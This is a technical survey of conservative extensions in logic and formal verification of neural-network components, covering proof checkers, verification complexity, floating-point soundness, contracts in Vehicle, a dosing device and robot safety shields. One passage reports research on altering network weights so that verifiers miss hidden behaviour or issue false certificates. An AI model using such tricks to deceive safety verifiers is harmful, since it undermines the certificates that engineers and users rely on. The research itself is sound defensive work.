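Even if definitions are conservative over the basic axioms, adding one to a large existing theory may not be conservative over that theory. Suppose a theory declares a Boolean constant c and a user later defines c as True. The extended theory proves c, which the original did not. Since c is a symbol of the original theory, the extension is not conservative in the ordinary sense, although nobody would object to the definition.

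The effect can spread to other symbols. In an example from Gengelbach and colleagues, a theory defines the order on lists in terms of the order on their elements, as in a dictionary. If someone later defines the order for a new type of element, we can prove more about lists of those elements, even though the definition for lists has not changed.

Gengelbach and colleagues therefore set aside every symbol that depends on the new definition, directly or through a chain of other symbols. They prove that any suitable model of the old theory can be turned into a model of the new one without changing the interpretation of the remaining symbols. The construction copies the interpretations of these independent symbols, then interprets the others one at a time by following their chains of dependencies. This process ends because the check has ruled out endless chains.

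A model is suitable if every constant introduced by specification equals its witness. Suppose a theory specifies two Boolean constants d and e only by the property d ≠ e. The witness for d is False, and the witness for e is "c implies True", which is always true. The old theory also has an unsuitable model, in which d is true and e is false. When a user defines c, d stays true because it does not depend on c. The construction gives e, which depends on c, the value of its witness, which is also true. Then d and e are equal, which violates the specification.

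The proof is machine-checked in HOL4, another proof assistant. An earlier proof on paper by Gengelbach and Weber relied on mistaken assumptions taken from Kunčar and Popescu. Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach (2020) found the mistakes when they formalised the argument that definitions preserve consistency in *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading*. The mistakes were fixable, but experts had missed them, so an argument for conservativity may itself need a machine-checked proof.

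Even the machine-checked theorem assumes that ZF set theory has a model. By Gödel's theorem, HOL cannot prove this if HOL is consistent. The theorem is also about models rather than provable formulas. Gengelbach and Weber had proved a corresponding result about provable formulas for ordinary constant definitions, but in 2021 the question was still open for constant specification.

### Checking the proof and checking the axioms

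Isabelle can record each proof in full so that a separate program can check it. Nipkow and Roßkopf (2021), in *Isabelle's Metalogic*, wrote such a checker and proved in Isabelle/HOL that it accepts only theorems that follow by Isabelle's rules. They chose to check individual proofs because Isabelle itself is a complicated program designed for speed. For example, its core runs tasks in parallel, which once made it unsound. The checker is slow, but it has handled moderately large theories in several logics.

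A proof checker confirms that a theorem follows from a theory's axioms, but it does not check whether those axioms form a conservative extension. In Isabelle, every definition adds an axiom. False follows from the circular definitions of c_bool and T, so a correct checker should accept a proof of False from them, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. A full safety certificate would need both a checked proof of each claim and evidence that the component's axioms are harmless.

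Some specification tools let engineers state this second requirement. The Heterogeneous Tool Set (Hets) works with specifications in many logics, including those written in the language CASL. An author can label a CASL extension as conservative, in the model-theoretic sense, or as definitional, meaning that every model of the smaller specification has exactly one expansion. Each label is a claim that still needs a proof, and Hets can confirm some of these claims automatically.

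In the braking example, D would qualify as "definitional", the loose description of the network would qualify only as "conservative", and D and L together would qualify as neither.

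## Whether a neural network can be written as axioms

The certificates described so far work only if the network can be written as an axiom, which is easy for two ReLUs. One might object that the internal logic of a real network, with millions of trained weights, cannot be axiomatised, so a theory containing the network cannot be a conservative extension of the core. Whether this objection succeeds depends on what "cannot be axiomatised" means.

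### A frozen network is a definition

Suppose training has finished, the weights are fixed, and the same input always gives the same output. The network is then a function that a computer can calculate. If it uses ReLUs, its definition needs only linear arithmetic, which means addition, order and multiplication by fixed numbers. The equation r = ReLU(z) is short for

(z ≥ 0 and r = z) or (z < 0 and r = 0).

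*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) notes that for this reason a theory needs no extra function symbol for ReLU, or for any other function made of straight pieces. A network with a million units gets a million such formulas, each defining one new symbol in terms of earlier ones. VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, is one of the networks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Its definition would be enormous but have the same form as D, and it would be conservative for the same reason.

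Other networks use smooth functions such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The engineers cannot define eˣ from addition and multiplication of real numbers, so they would first have to add a symbol for it, with axioms that are true of the real exponential. The extension is still conservative if the core's arithmetic is Tarski's theory of the real numbers, which proves or refutes every sentence in its own language. Suppose the enlarged theory proves an old formula φ. Then it also proves "for all values of d, s, Clear and Go, if the core's axioms about them hold, so does φ". This sentence is true and mentions only addition, multiplication and order (we can spell out the truth values of Clear and Go case by case). Tarski's theory therefore proves it, so the core already proves φ.

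For some systems, we can list the outputs as they appear but can't tell in advance whether a particular output will ever appear. An AI agent that keeps writing statements for as long as it runs might be such a system. William Craig proved in 1953 that if a computer can list a theory's theorems, the theory has a set of axioms that a computer can recognise. If φ is the nth formula on the list, the corresponding axiom is "φ and φ and ... and φ", with n copies. To test whether a formula is an axiom, a computer counts the copies, runs the list up to that number, and checks whether the formula there is φ.

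Craig's theorem does not guarantee that adding those axioms is conservative. If the agent writes "Clear" and we adopt its statements as axioms, the extended theory proves Clear, whether or not the core does. An extension can also be conservative even if no computer can list its axioms. For example, we can add a new symbol f for any function on the whole numbers, even one that no computer can calculate, with one axiom, f(a) = b, for each input. We can interpret f in every model of the core by giving it these values on the ordinary whole numbers and any values on other objects, so the extension is conservative. Even if a network could not be axiomatised, then, adding it might still be conservative.

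A list of outputs is much weaker than a definition, though. D proves that the score is at least 4 for every reading from 5 to 10, which no finite number of facts such as N(5) = 4 and N(6) = 6 can prove.

### Reasoning from the definition can take too long

The usual verification question is whether some allowed input gives an unsafe output. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) credits the paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex with proving that this question is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A computer can therefore quickly check a proposed unsafe input, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose answers are quick to check.

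The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Suppose a puzzle asks for truth values of A, B and C that satisfy several conditions, one of which is "A or not B or C". Let a, b and c be inputs between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true. Then

1 − ReLU(b − a − c)

is 1 if the condition is true and 0 if it is false. To exclude inputs such as 0.5, the network also computes ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1), which is 0 only when a is 0 or 1, and does the same for b and c. An input that makes every condition 1 and every one of these checks 0 solves the puzzle. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from puzzles in this way, half of them with solutions, to test whether verifiers give correct answers.

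Proving a network safe requires showing that no unsafe input exists. According to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), this is coNP-complete for ReLU specifications. Most computer scientists believe that such problems have no general system of short, quickly checkable proofs. If they are right, some safe networks have no short certificate of safety, even though every unsafe network has a short proof that it is unsafe.

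Verifiers calculate bounds and split the problem when the bounds are too loose. For the braking network, with s between 0 and 10, the first ReLU lies between 0 and 14 and the second between 0 and 6. Treating them as independent gives a score between −6 and 14, although the true range is 0 to 8. Splitting at s = 7 recovers the true range. Below 7, the second ReLU is 0 and the first is at most 8, so the score lies between 0 and 8. Above 7, both ReLUs are active and the score is (2s − 6) − (2s − 14) = 8. One split was enough here, but n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) therefore calculates tighter joint bounds for a few selected units. Its verifier solved 49% more problems than before.

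For smooth activation functions, there may be no algorithm that works. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* proves that an algorithm exists for networks with units such as sigmoid, tanh and ReLU if and only if one exists for deciding every sentence about the real numbers with addition, multiplication and the exponential. Tarski posed that second problem, and the lecture notes still listed it as open in April 2026. *Verisig* (2018) points out that such an algorithm exists if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true.

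The difficulty comes from asking for exact answers. *Verisig* argues that an algorithm exists if every constraint may be violated by a small amount. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) reports that a robust version of the question is NP-complete for tanh, sigmoid and several other smooth functions. For some of them, such as arctan, the exact version is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

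The practical limits depend on the question as well as the network. A standard benchmark, ACAS Xu, consists of 45 collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, each with five inputs, 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per question. The proposers of its vision transformers made them shallower and narrower than usual, which left about 70,000 parameters. VGGNet16 is far larger, but some of the questions about it concern changes to a single pixel. Verifiers did not necessarily solve every question about these networks.

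Ladner and colleagues also describe a test of the competition's winning verifier on six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. The verifier had 1,000 seconds per question and ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 questions, including 14% of those for the worst network. Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of one very wide layer can take up 4 gigabytes before the verifier has stored any bounds. By splitting the weights between two graphics processors, they obtained a complete proof for a network that classifies images into 100 categories.

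None of this affects the certificate for T + D, which requires no calculation with the weights. The difficulty appears when we add the link rule L. To find out that D and L add the claim s ≥ 5 → d ≥ 20, we had to work out which readings score at least 4. For a large network, that is a verification problem over the whole input range, whereas most image benchmarks cover only small changes to a given picture. The engineers might know that the link rule adds some claim about the road but be unable to find out which one.

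### The function that runs on the car

D describes a function on real numbers, but computers store most numbers in floating point, which has a fixed number of binary digits. They round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Graphics processors split long sums into parts and may add them in a different order on different machines, or even on different runs.

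Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show how much a network's real-number function can differ from the function that runs. They altered a network for recognising handwritten digits so that its behaviour depended on the precision or order of the arithmetic. It classified 98.11% of test images correctly in some computing environments and 0.11% in others. For one of the altered networks, changing the number of images the graphics processor handled at once switched accuracy between these two levels. Every verifier they tested missed the hidden behaviour in at least some of the networks. The verifiers had correctly bounded the real-number function, which differed from the function that ran.

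Formally verifying the verifier does not solve this problem. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined an earlier, formally verified certifier that calculates in exact fractions. To certify that a small change of size ε cannot change an image's classification, it checks that the winning class leads every other class by more than L × ε, where L here is a bound on how fast the lead can shrink.

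For three ordinary networks, Murray found pairs of inputs that the certifier wrongly guaranteed would get the same class. But the inputs in each pair differed by at most about two millionths, far less than any change of practical interest. At the usual values of ε, a search starting from certified test images found no errors. Murray then altered the weights of the digit network so that large numbers cancelled exactly in real arithmetic but left rounding errors in floating point. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found a nearby image that the running network classified differently. Similar changes to a network trained on small colour photographs produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of those issued.

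These results suggest that rounding is a minor problem for ordinary networks of this kind, but a serious one if somebody with access to the weights wants to deceive the verifier. T + D is still conservative in either case, but it is wrong to assume that y is the number the car's computer produces.

One way to repair D is to allow for error, as in the earlier example where the output was uncertain by up to 1 and the link rule's new claim weakened to s ≥ 5.5 → Clear. Murray's new certifier does this. It bounds how far rounding can move the outputs for every input within ε of the given one, and requires a correspondingly larger lead. It rejects all the false certificates and takes milliseconds per image. Murray proved the theory in the Rocq proof assistant, but the program that runs the checks is separate and unverified.

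Another repair is to define the floating-point calculation itself. There are only finitely many floating-point inputs, so such a definition always exists for a fixed precision and order of operations, but it is much harder to reason from. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general software verifiers on networks written as ordinary programs and found that the verifiers could handle at most 64 to 512 neurons. If the order of operations varies unpredictably, the axiom can state that y is one of the possible results. This is still conservative, because at least one result always exists.

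Engineers also need a way to state which of these functions they mean. The first version of VNN-LIB, the standard language for verification questions, did not let users specify whether a question was about real numbers or 32-bit floating point. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) adds number types and gives every question a precise mathematical meaning. Networks come in separate files, usually in the ONNX format, so the meaning of a question also depends on the meaning of the file. Roy and colleagues therefore define a "network theory" (an interface, not a theory in the logical sense). It lists what a file format must supply, including the values each number type can take, the arithmetic operations on them, and the exact function each file represents. They checked the whole standard in a proof assistant.

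Somebody still has to supply this information for ONNX, which has no formal semantics. A working group formed in 2024 to write one for part of the format, but Roy and colleagues report that it has announced no release date. So VNN-LIB 2.0 lets an engineer state precisely what D should define, but that statement depends on a formal semantics for ONNX that does not yet exist. Even with that semantics, the engineer would need separate evidence that the car's chip follows it.

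The competition has faced the same gap. In earlier years, the organisers accepted a counterexample if it violated a property to within a small tolerance. In principle, one verifier could prove a property while another refuted it, and both would be marked correct. In 2026 the organisers ran every counterexample in one fixed software environment, and a counterexample could overrule another verifier's proof only if it violated the property exactly. They acknowledge that the verdict on borderline cases can still depend on details of the arithmetic.

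### When the weights or the prompt change

Retraining replaces N with another function N′. The new definition is conservative too, but the engineers have to remove the old axiom or give each version its own symbol. If they keep both y = N(s) and y = N′(s), the theory proves N(s) = N′(s), which rules out every sensor reading on which the two versions disagree.

A prompt or a memory doesn't change the definition if we treat it as an input. A chatbot's next word depends on its weights, the conversation so far, anything it has stored, and the random numbers it uses to choose between likely words. A single function F can take all of these as inputs, so one definition covers every version that runs on the same program.

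However, what engineers prove about F for one set of weights may be false for another. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) speed up verification by up to 1.9 times by reusing combinations of active and inactive units that earlier runs have ruled out. Their proof that this is safe holds only if the network is unchanged and the new question is a narrower version of the old one, so it no longer applies after retraining.

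Some facts still hold when the network changes slightly. Suppose the core already proves s ≥ 4.9 → Clear, and that N′ never differs from N by more than 0.2. If N′(s) ≥ 4, then N(s) ≥ 3.8, so 2s − 6 ≥ 3.8 and s ≥ 4.9. The core therefore already proves Clear, and the link rule adds nothing for any such N′. The engineers can certify all these networks at once, but they must check that each new version is within 0.2 of N.

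### Two impossibility arguments from 2026

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that no fixed verifier can certify all safe behaviour once the behaviour is complex enough. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan encodes an input, an output and a policy as one string x. The theory T must prove only true sentences, a computer must be able to list its theorems, and T must be able to express both "x complies with the policy" and "x has complexity greater than n". The theorem is that for all large enough n, T proves no sentence of the form

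x complies with the policy, and x has complexity greater than n.

The proof uses a program that searches T's proofs until it finds such a sentence and then prints x. The only part of the program that depends on n is the number n itself, which takes roughly log n digits to write. For large n the program is therefore shorter than n, so x has complexity below n, which contradicts the sentence that T proved.

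Hasan's conclusion that T cannot certify every compliant case above a given complexity does not follow. The proof still works without the words "x complies with the policy", so it shows only that T cannot prove that x is complex. To certify a case, T only has to prove that the case complies. Suppose the policy is that the braking network's score stays between 0 and 8, and a sensor reading s has a million random digits. If s complies, T can prove it by calculating N(s), even though s is very complex. If a computer can check compliance, a theory with enough arithmetic can prove that each compliant case complies, however complex the case is.

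Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each output instead. But Hasan defines verification as the existence of a proof in T, so if the conclusion were correct, some compliant outputs would have no such proof to attach.

Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, considers a system that repeatedly proposes changes to itself, and a gate that accepts or rejects them. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe change at step n, and tₙ the probability that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens wants the sum of all the δₙ to be finite, so that the total risk is bounded, and the sum of all the tₙ to be infinite, so that the system keeps improving.

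The theorem assumes that δₙ is at most c/nᵖ for some p > 1, and that safe and unsafe changes overlap in a sense that implies tₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β, where 1/p < β < 1. Then tₙ is at most a constant divided by n^(pβ), and since pβ > 1, the sum of the tₙ is finite. For example, with p = 2 and β = 3/4, tₙ shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^1.5. A gate that becomes strict fast enough to bound the risk therefore eventually stops accepting improvements.

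Scrivens tested 18 classifiers as gates for a robot controller with 240 parameters, and all failed. Any gate with a constant rate of false acceptances above zero must fail, because the sum of the δₙ is then infinite. The failures of classifiers that stay fixed during the run therefore add little to the theorem.

Scrivens then offers a gate that succeeds, which accepts a change only if the new parameters lie within a distance r of parameters already known to be safe. The distance r is the safety margin of the known controller divided by a bound on how fast behaviour can change with the parameters. For the robot, r was about 0.0073. The gate accepted all 500 proposed changes, and none were unsafe. However, these changes were about 30 times smaller than those in the classifier tests. The gate would have rejected a typical change of the larger size, which has a length of about 0.15.

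Scrivens takes this to show that the impossibility applies to classification but not to verification. The overlap assumption seems to be a better explanation. It implies that if unsafe changes never fall in some region, safe ones never do either. Safe changes fall in the ball of radius r and unsafe ones don't, so the assumption is false for a gate that sees the parameters themselves. Proof that some region is safe is what helps, but for a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, Scrivens had only estimates of how fast behaviour changes, so the gate's guarantee there depends on those estimates being high enough.

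Neither argument shows that a changing network makes an extension non-conservative. Scrivens's theorem concerns statistical gates, and a definition is conservative whichever version of the weights the gate accepts.

### What "pedestrian" means

The objection could also be about meaning. A formula can state exactly how a network turns pixels into the label "pedestrian", but nobody knows a formula for which pixels show a pedestrian, which is largely why engineers use a network.

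Verification benchmarks mostly avoid this problem. A typical image benchmark tests whether small changes to a picture leave the label unchanged, regardless of whether the label was right. One benchmark in the 2026 competition is closer to the braking example, since it tests whether a network correctly estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead. To turn this into a formula, the benchmark uses a second network that generates a camera image for any given distance. A proof then shows that the estimate matches the distance given to the second network, but it applies to real roads only to the extent that the generated images resemble them.

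Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues use the label "pedestrian" as an example in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026). They want a perception component to report its evidence, its uncertainty, and the place, time and conditions for which the label is valid, so that later components do not treat the label as fact. They accept that the connection between observations and symbols is often incomplete in open environments, and that better perception alone cannot remove the resulting uncertainty.

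Critics of guaranteed-safety programmes such as ARIA's regard this as a basic weakness. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, quotes several of them. Andrew Dickson argues that proofs can only be about simplified and uncertain representations of the world, and gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose guarantee covered the onboard software but not the physical landing. Tom Dietterich argues that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because that would require a perfect account of what we do not know.

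The defence agrees that the guarantees are about a model of the world, but argues that the model can be inexact without being wrong. For example, "the temperature stays below 50" can be true even if nobody can predict the temperature. A specification can also be deliberately stricter than necessary. The defence suggests showing that a virus cannot infect people by checking that none of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. This would also forbid some useful gene therapies, but it avoids simulating a whole body. If observations depart from the model, a monitor can switch to a simpler backup controller. The defence adds that other approaches to AI safety also rely on assumptions about the world, and often leave them unstated.

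This reply works best when engineers can describe the danger in terms they can measure. A braking system that stops for every solid object within 20 metres does not need a definition of a pedestrian, although it will also stop for cardboard boxes. Defenders of the approach concede that it does not suit chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. The critics are right that a proof cannot supply the missing meaning, but an extension can be conservative without it. A theory can contain "Pedestrian" as a new symbol with no axioms, which adds no claims in the old vocabulary but also does not help determine when the car should brake.

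## Rules that link a network's output to safety claims

A symbol like "Pedestrian" is useful for braking only if someone adds a link rule like L, an axiom that draws a conclusion from the network's label.

Once a network has a definition, adding a link rule either adds nothing or breaks conservativity. Let the rule R be a formula that mentions the output y and otherwise only core symbols. Replacing y by N(s) turns R into a formula R′ in the core vocabulary, and T + D proves that the two are equivalent. If T proves R′, then T + D already proves R, so the rule is redundant. If T does not prove R′, then adding R makes R′ a new theorem in the core vocabulary, so the extension is not conservative. A narrower Γ can let the rule pass, but only by excluding the core formulas that become newly provable.

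### Proved and assumed contracts

Engineers often describe a component by a contract, which states what the component guarantees, given stated assumptions about its inputs. One contract for the braking network is

if 0 ≤ s ≤ 10 and y ≥ 4, then s ≥ 5.

This follows from the definition of N by arithmetic. For a large network, a verifier might need days to find the proof, but the result is still a theorem of T + D, so adding it as an axiom adds no new theorems.

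The rule "if y ≥ 4, then the road is clear" looks much the same. But no calculation with the weights can establish it, because the weights don't determine how the sensor responds to obstacles. The engineers have to assume it. They can, however, split L into parts and see where the assumption lies:

- y ≥ 4 → s ≥ 5 (proved of the network)
- s ≥ 5 → d ≥ 20 (assumed about the sensor)
- d ≥ 20 → Clear (already in the core)

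Only the second line adds safety content, and it doesn't mention the network. Engineers can test that line by placing obstacles at known distances and recording the sensor's readings. If they retrain the network, they have to prove the first line again, but their sensor measurements remain valid.

The split is less useful for a network that classifies camera images. The assumed part would be "whenever the camera produces an image in this set, the road is clear", and usually the only known description of the set is "the images that this network scores highly". The assumption then depends on the weights, so the engineers have to retest it after each round of training.

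### Joining two proofs with Vehicle

*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework for using proved contracts inside larger proofs. Its example is a car driving in a crosswind on a straight road 6 metres wide. At each step, a neural controller takes the current and previous sensor readings, a and b, of the car's distance from the centre line and outputs a change in sideways velocity, c(a, b). The sensor is never off by more than 0.25, and the wind speed never shifts by more than 1 per step. The goal is to prove that the car never leaves the road.

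The proof requires one contract from the controller. For all readings a and b between −3.25 and 3.25,

|c(a, b) + 2a − b| < 1.25.

The number 1.25 comes from a calculation of the car's next position. If neither the wind nor the controller changed anything, the car would move as far sideways in the next step as it did in the last one. Its next position is therefore 2p − q + c(a, b) plus the shift in the wind, where p is the current position and q the previous one. Replacing p and q with the readings a and b changes 2p − q by at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. So the next position is less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre, and the road's edge is at 3 metres. The next reading is then within 3.25 metres of the centre, so the contract applies again, and by induction the car stays on the road for any number of steps.

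This calculation works for every controller that meets the contract, but it depends on its assumptions. If the sensor could be off by 0.5, the sum would be 3.75 and the proof would fail, even though the network still met its contract.

There is a complication, because the network doesn't take its inputs in metres. The software first converts each reading a to (a + 4)/8, a number between 0 and 1. The full proof therefore has three parts:

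1. Any controller that meets the contract in metres keeps the car on the road.
2. Any network that meets the converted contract also meets the contract in metres, once the conversion is included.
3. This particular network meets the converted contract.

A proof assistant handles the first part well and a neural network verifier handles the third, but neither handles the second well. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues call this difficulty the "embedding gap". Without a common language, engineers write the contract separately for training, for the verifier and for the proof assistant, and judge informally that the three versions agree. In Vehicle they write it once, in metres, and the compiler turns it into a training penalty, queries for the verifier Marabou, and a statement for the proof assistant.

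*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) extends Vehicle to four proof assistants and proves the car theorem in each. In Rocq, for example, the proof represents the network as an opaque function, a new symbol with no definition. An axiom asserts that this function meets the contract, and Marabou's result justifies the axiom.

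This extension is conservative because the function b − 2a meets the contract, since b − 2a + 2a − b = 0. Any model of the core can therefore be expanded by interpreting the opaque function as b − 2a, whatever the real network does. Marabou's result matters because it shows that the axiom is true of the network in the car. If Marabou had wrongly accepted a bad network, the extension would still be conservative and the theorem about the opaque function would still hold, but the car could leave the road.

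A contract that no function can meet would make the theory inconsistent if it were added as an axiom. The Isabelle/HOL version avoids this by placing the network and its contract in a "locale", a context with stated assumptions, instead of adding an axiom. Every result then has the form "for any function that meets the contract, ...". If the contract were impossible to meet, these results would be vacuous but would not introduce a contradiction.

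In Agda and Rocq, the export also connects the proof to a particular file. Vehicle stores a hash (a short fingerprint) of the network that Marabou verified, so the old result can't be applied unnoticed to a retrained network. The Isabelle/HOL and Imandra versions don't yet have this check.

Daggitt and colleagues consider it impractical for now to define the whole network inside the proof assistant. Earlier attempts handled only 3 of the roughly 3,500 kinds of network operation in the PyTorch library's format, and ran into trouble with larger networks. Because the network stays outside, the proof assistant has to trust Vehicle's compiler and Marabou. Daggitt and colleagues expect that it will be possible to import and check the proofs that newer verifiers produce.

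### A dosing device

The main case study in the 2026 paper is a device that administers the antibiotic vancomycin. Its network takes five inputs: the drug concentration in the patient's blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The network has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 units, and about 9,000 parameters in total. Its one output is the next dose. The property to prove is that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however many doses the device gives.

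After a single dose, the concentration rises to a peak and then falls. The device must wait between doses for at least as long as a dose takes to peak, so whenever it gives a new dose, the contributions of all earlier ones are already falling. The contract for the network is

current concentration + peak of the new dose ≤ safe limit.

From then on, the old contributions only shrink and the new one never exceeds its peak. The total therefore stays within the limit until the next dose, when the contract applies again. Marabou verified the contract for this network, and a Rocq proof of about 1,200 lines establishes the rest. The peak's height involves exponentials, so the version of the contract given to Marabou uses fixed numbers as bounds, which the Rocq proof shows to be correct. According to Daggitt and colleagues, this is the first proof in a general-purpose proof assistant that a neural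 controller keeps a continuously changing system safe for unlimited time.

The result still depends on several unproved assumptions about the patient. The equation for the concentration treats the body as a single volume of blood and needs the rates at which this patient absorbs and eliminates the drug. The Rocq proof covers any two different positive rates, but Marabou checks the network only for particular values, so a patient with other rates needs a new check. The proof also assumes that the network receives exactly the concentration the equation predicts, whereas the car example allowed for measurement error. The contract covers only temperatures from 36.5 to 40 and ages from 18 to 89.

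A network that always outputs a dose of 0 would meet the contract, so the proof rules out overdoses but gives no evidence that the device treats the infection. Daggitt and colleagues trained their network, with the contract as part of the training, to show that the contract can be met.

### Starting from a proved control envelope

The car and the dosing device needed new proofs about the system around the network. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents VerSAILLE, an approach that reuses existing proofs from control theory. Such a proof often concerns a control envelope, which specifies the permitted actions for each situation. The proof shows that the system stays safe whichever permitted action the controller takes. Teuber and colleagues write envelopes in differential dynamic logic, the logic used by the prover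 KeYmaera X.

The envelope determines the network's contract, which requires the network to choose a permitted action in every situation the model covers. If a network verifier can prove that the network meets this contract, the envelope's guarantee, which holds for unlimited time, also applies to the network.

Teuber and colleagues tested the approach on a standard benchmark in which a network helps aircraft avoid collisions by changing altitude. They proved safety for some scenarios. For the unsafe ones, they listed all the regions where the contract fails. This list is more useful to an engineer than a single counterexample because it shows where the aircraft would need a different controller.

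If the envelope and its proof belong to the core, the verified network adds no safety claims. The core already contained the assumptions about how aircraft move. The link between the two proofs was a weak point, however. Daggitt and colleagues, who include Teuber, point out that one proof was in KeYmaera X and the other in a separate verifier, and that people joined them by hand. No program checked that both tools used the same contract.

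### A small safety module in a robot

Robots increasingly use large models that process images and language, and these are far too big for today's verifiers. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, divide the robot's software so that the large model needs no contract beyond a range for its outputs. The model turns the camera image and the instruction into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A separate safety module, with only two layers of 32 units, combines this list with direct measurements, such as 11 laser distances, to choose the action.

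A safety property forbids certain actions for certain measurements, such as driving forward when the lasers detect something close ahead. The property has to hold for *every* list of numbers the large model could produce. Wherever the verifier establishes this, a hallucination in the large model can't lead to a forbidden action.

The verifier could not establish it for every input. For the remaining inputs, a "shield" checks each action while the robot is running and replaces unsafe ones. Corsi and colleagues tested the design in simulation, using two large models for the indoor task.

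| Task | Certified share of inputs | Violations without shield | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D playground | 99.4% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Indoor, custom model | 78.9% | 1.3% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 2.7% | 80.1% | 68.2% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 1.6% | 89.6% | 87.2% |

With the shield on, no violations occurred in any of the tasks. The shield replaced at most 1.13% of actions, but with SmolVLA, an off-the-shelf robot model, the success rate still fell by 12 percentage points. Corsi and colleagues also ran a version of the indoor task on a physical robot. In 18 runs with the shield there were no collisions, compared with a collision rate of 27.8% without it, and the robot reached its goal equally often either way. Eighteen runs is a small sample, though, and a true collision rate of 15% would still give about a 5% chance of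 seeing no collisions.

"Certified" has a weaker meaning here than in the car proof. The verifier relies partly on random sampling, and it guarantees with 99.99% confidence (97.6% for the physical robot) that at most 0.5% of the certified inputs violate a property. The 0.5% measures volume, but a robot doesn't spend equal time in every part of the input space, so Corsi and colleagues multiply it by the highest density with which the robot visits any inputs. If that density were 100 times what an even spread would give, the bound for the custom indoor model would be 0.5% × 100 × 78.9%, or about 39%. With 11 measurements and 12 numbers from the large model, the density could easily be much higher. The absence of violations in the tests is better evidence of safety than this bound.

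The properties also concern measurements rather than obstacles. The step from "the lasers detect nothing close ahead" to "nothing is close ahead" is an assumption about calibration, like s ≥ 5 → d ≥ 20. Some dangers don't show up in such measurements. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a glass cup that a robot should not put down near the edge of a table.

### What happens when programs write the links

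In all these designs, people wrote the contracts one at a time. A system with a large vocabulary might need thousands of link rules, and its designers would be tempted to generate them automatically. The best measurements of the likely results come from ontology matching, in which a program compares two ontologies and proposes links such as "'lung' here means the same as 'lung' there". This evidence is indirect, because the links connect two vocabularies written by people rather than a network's output and the world. Like L, though, they carry conclusions from one vocabulary into another.

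Researchers in this field use a *conservativity principle*, under which links should not create new relationships between classes from the same ontology. Testing for full conservativity is too slow or impossible for many ontologies, so researchers approximate it. A reasoner combines both ontologies with the links and derives every statement of the form "every A is a B" in which A and B are names from the same original ontology. Each such statement that the original ontology did not already imply counts as a violation. This tests Γ-conservativity for a Γ that contains only statements of this form, so a count of zero doesn't show that the extension is conservative.

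Solimando, Jimenez-Ruiz and Guerrini (2017), in *Minimizing conservativity violations in ontology alignments*, present a method for detecting such violations and reducing their number. They tested it on data from the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI), which compares matching programs every year.

A single wrong link can cause many violations. Suppose it places a class with 100 subclasses under a class that has 9 broader classes above it. Each of the 101 classes then falls under 10 new ones, which makes 1,010 violations.

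Links made by people can also cause violations. One of the OAEI's tests uses seven ontologies about organising conferences. In *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025*, Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues score the programs against a set of reference links that experts had curated by hand. The organisers had to correct that set because it violated the conservativity principle.

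However, OAEI (2025) cautions that a violation isn't always a mistake, because a new statement can be correct even if neither ontology implied it. Its list of the most frequent violations includes both kinds. "Every invited speaker is a conference participant" seems true, and its absence from the ontology may be an oversight. "Every record of attendance is a city" is wrong. The check doesn't distinguish between the two, so someone who knows the subject has to decide which to keep.

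### Language models and repairs

The same test gives violation counts for recent programs, including some that use language models. In the next table, precision is the share of a program's links that are in the reference set, and recall is the share of the reference set that the program found. The last column gives the total violations over 21 pairs of ontologies.

| Program | Precision | Recall | Violations |
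|---|---|---|---|
| ALIN | 0.62 | 0.68 | 111 |
| Agent-OM | 0.64 | 0.59 | 101 |
| LogMapLt | 0.68 | 0.47 | 97 |
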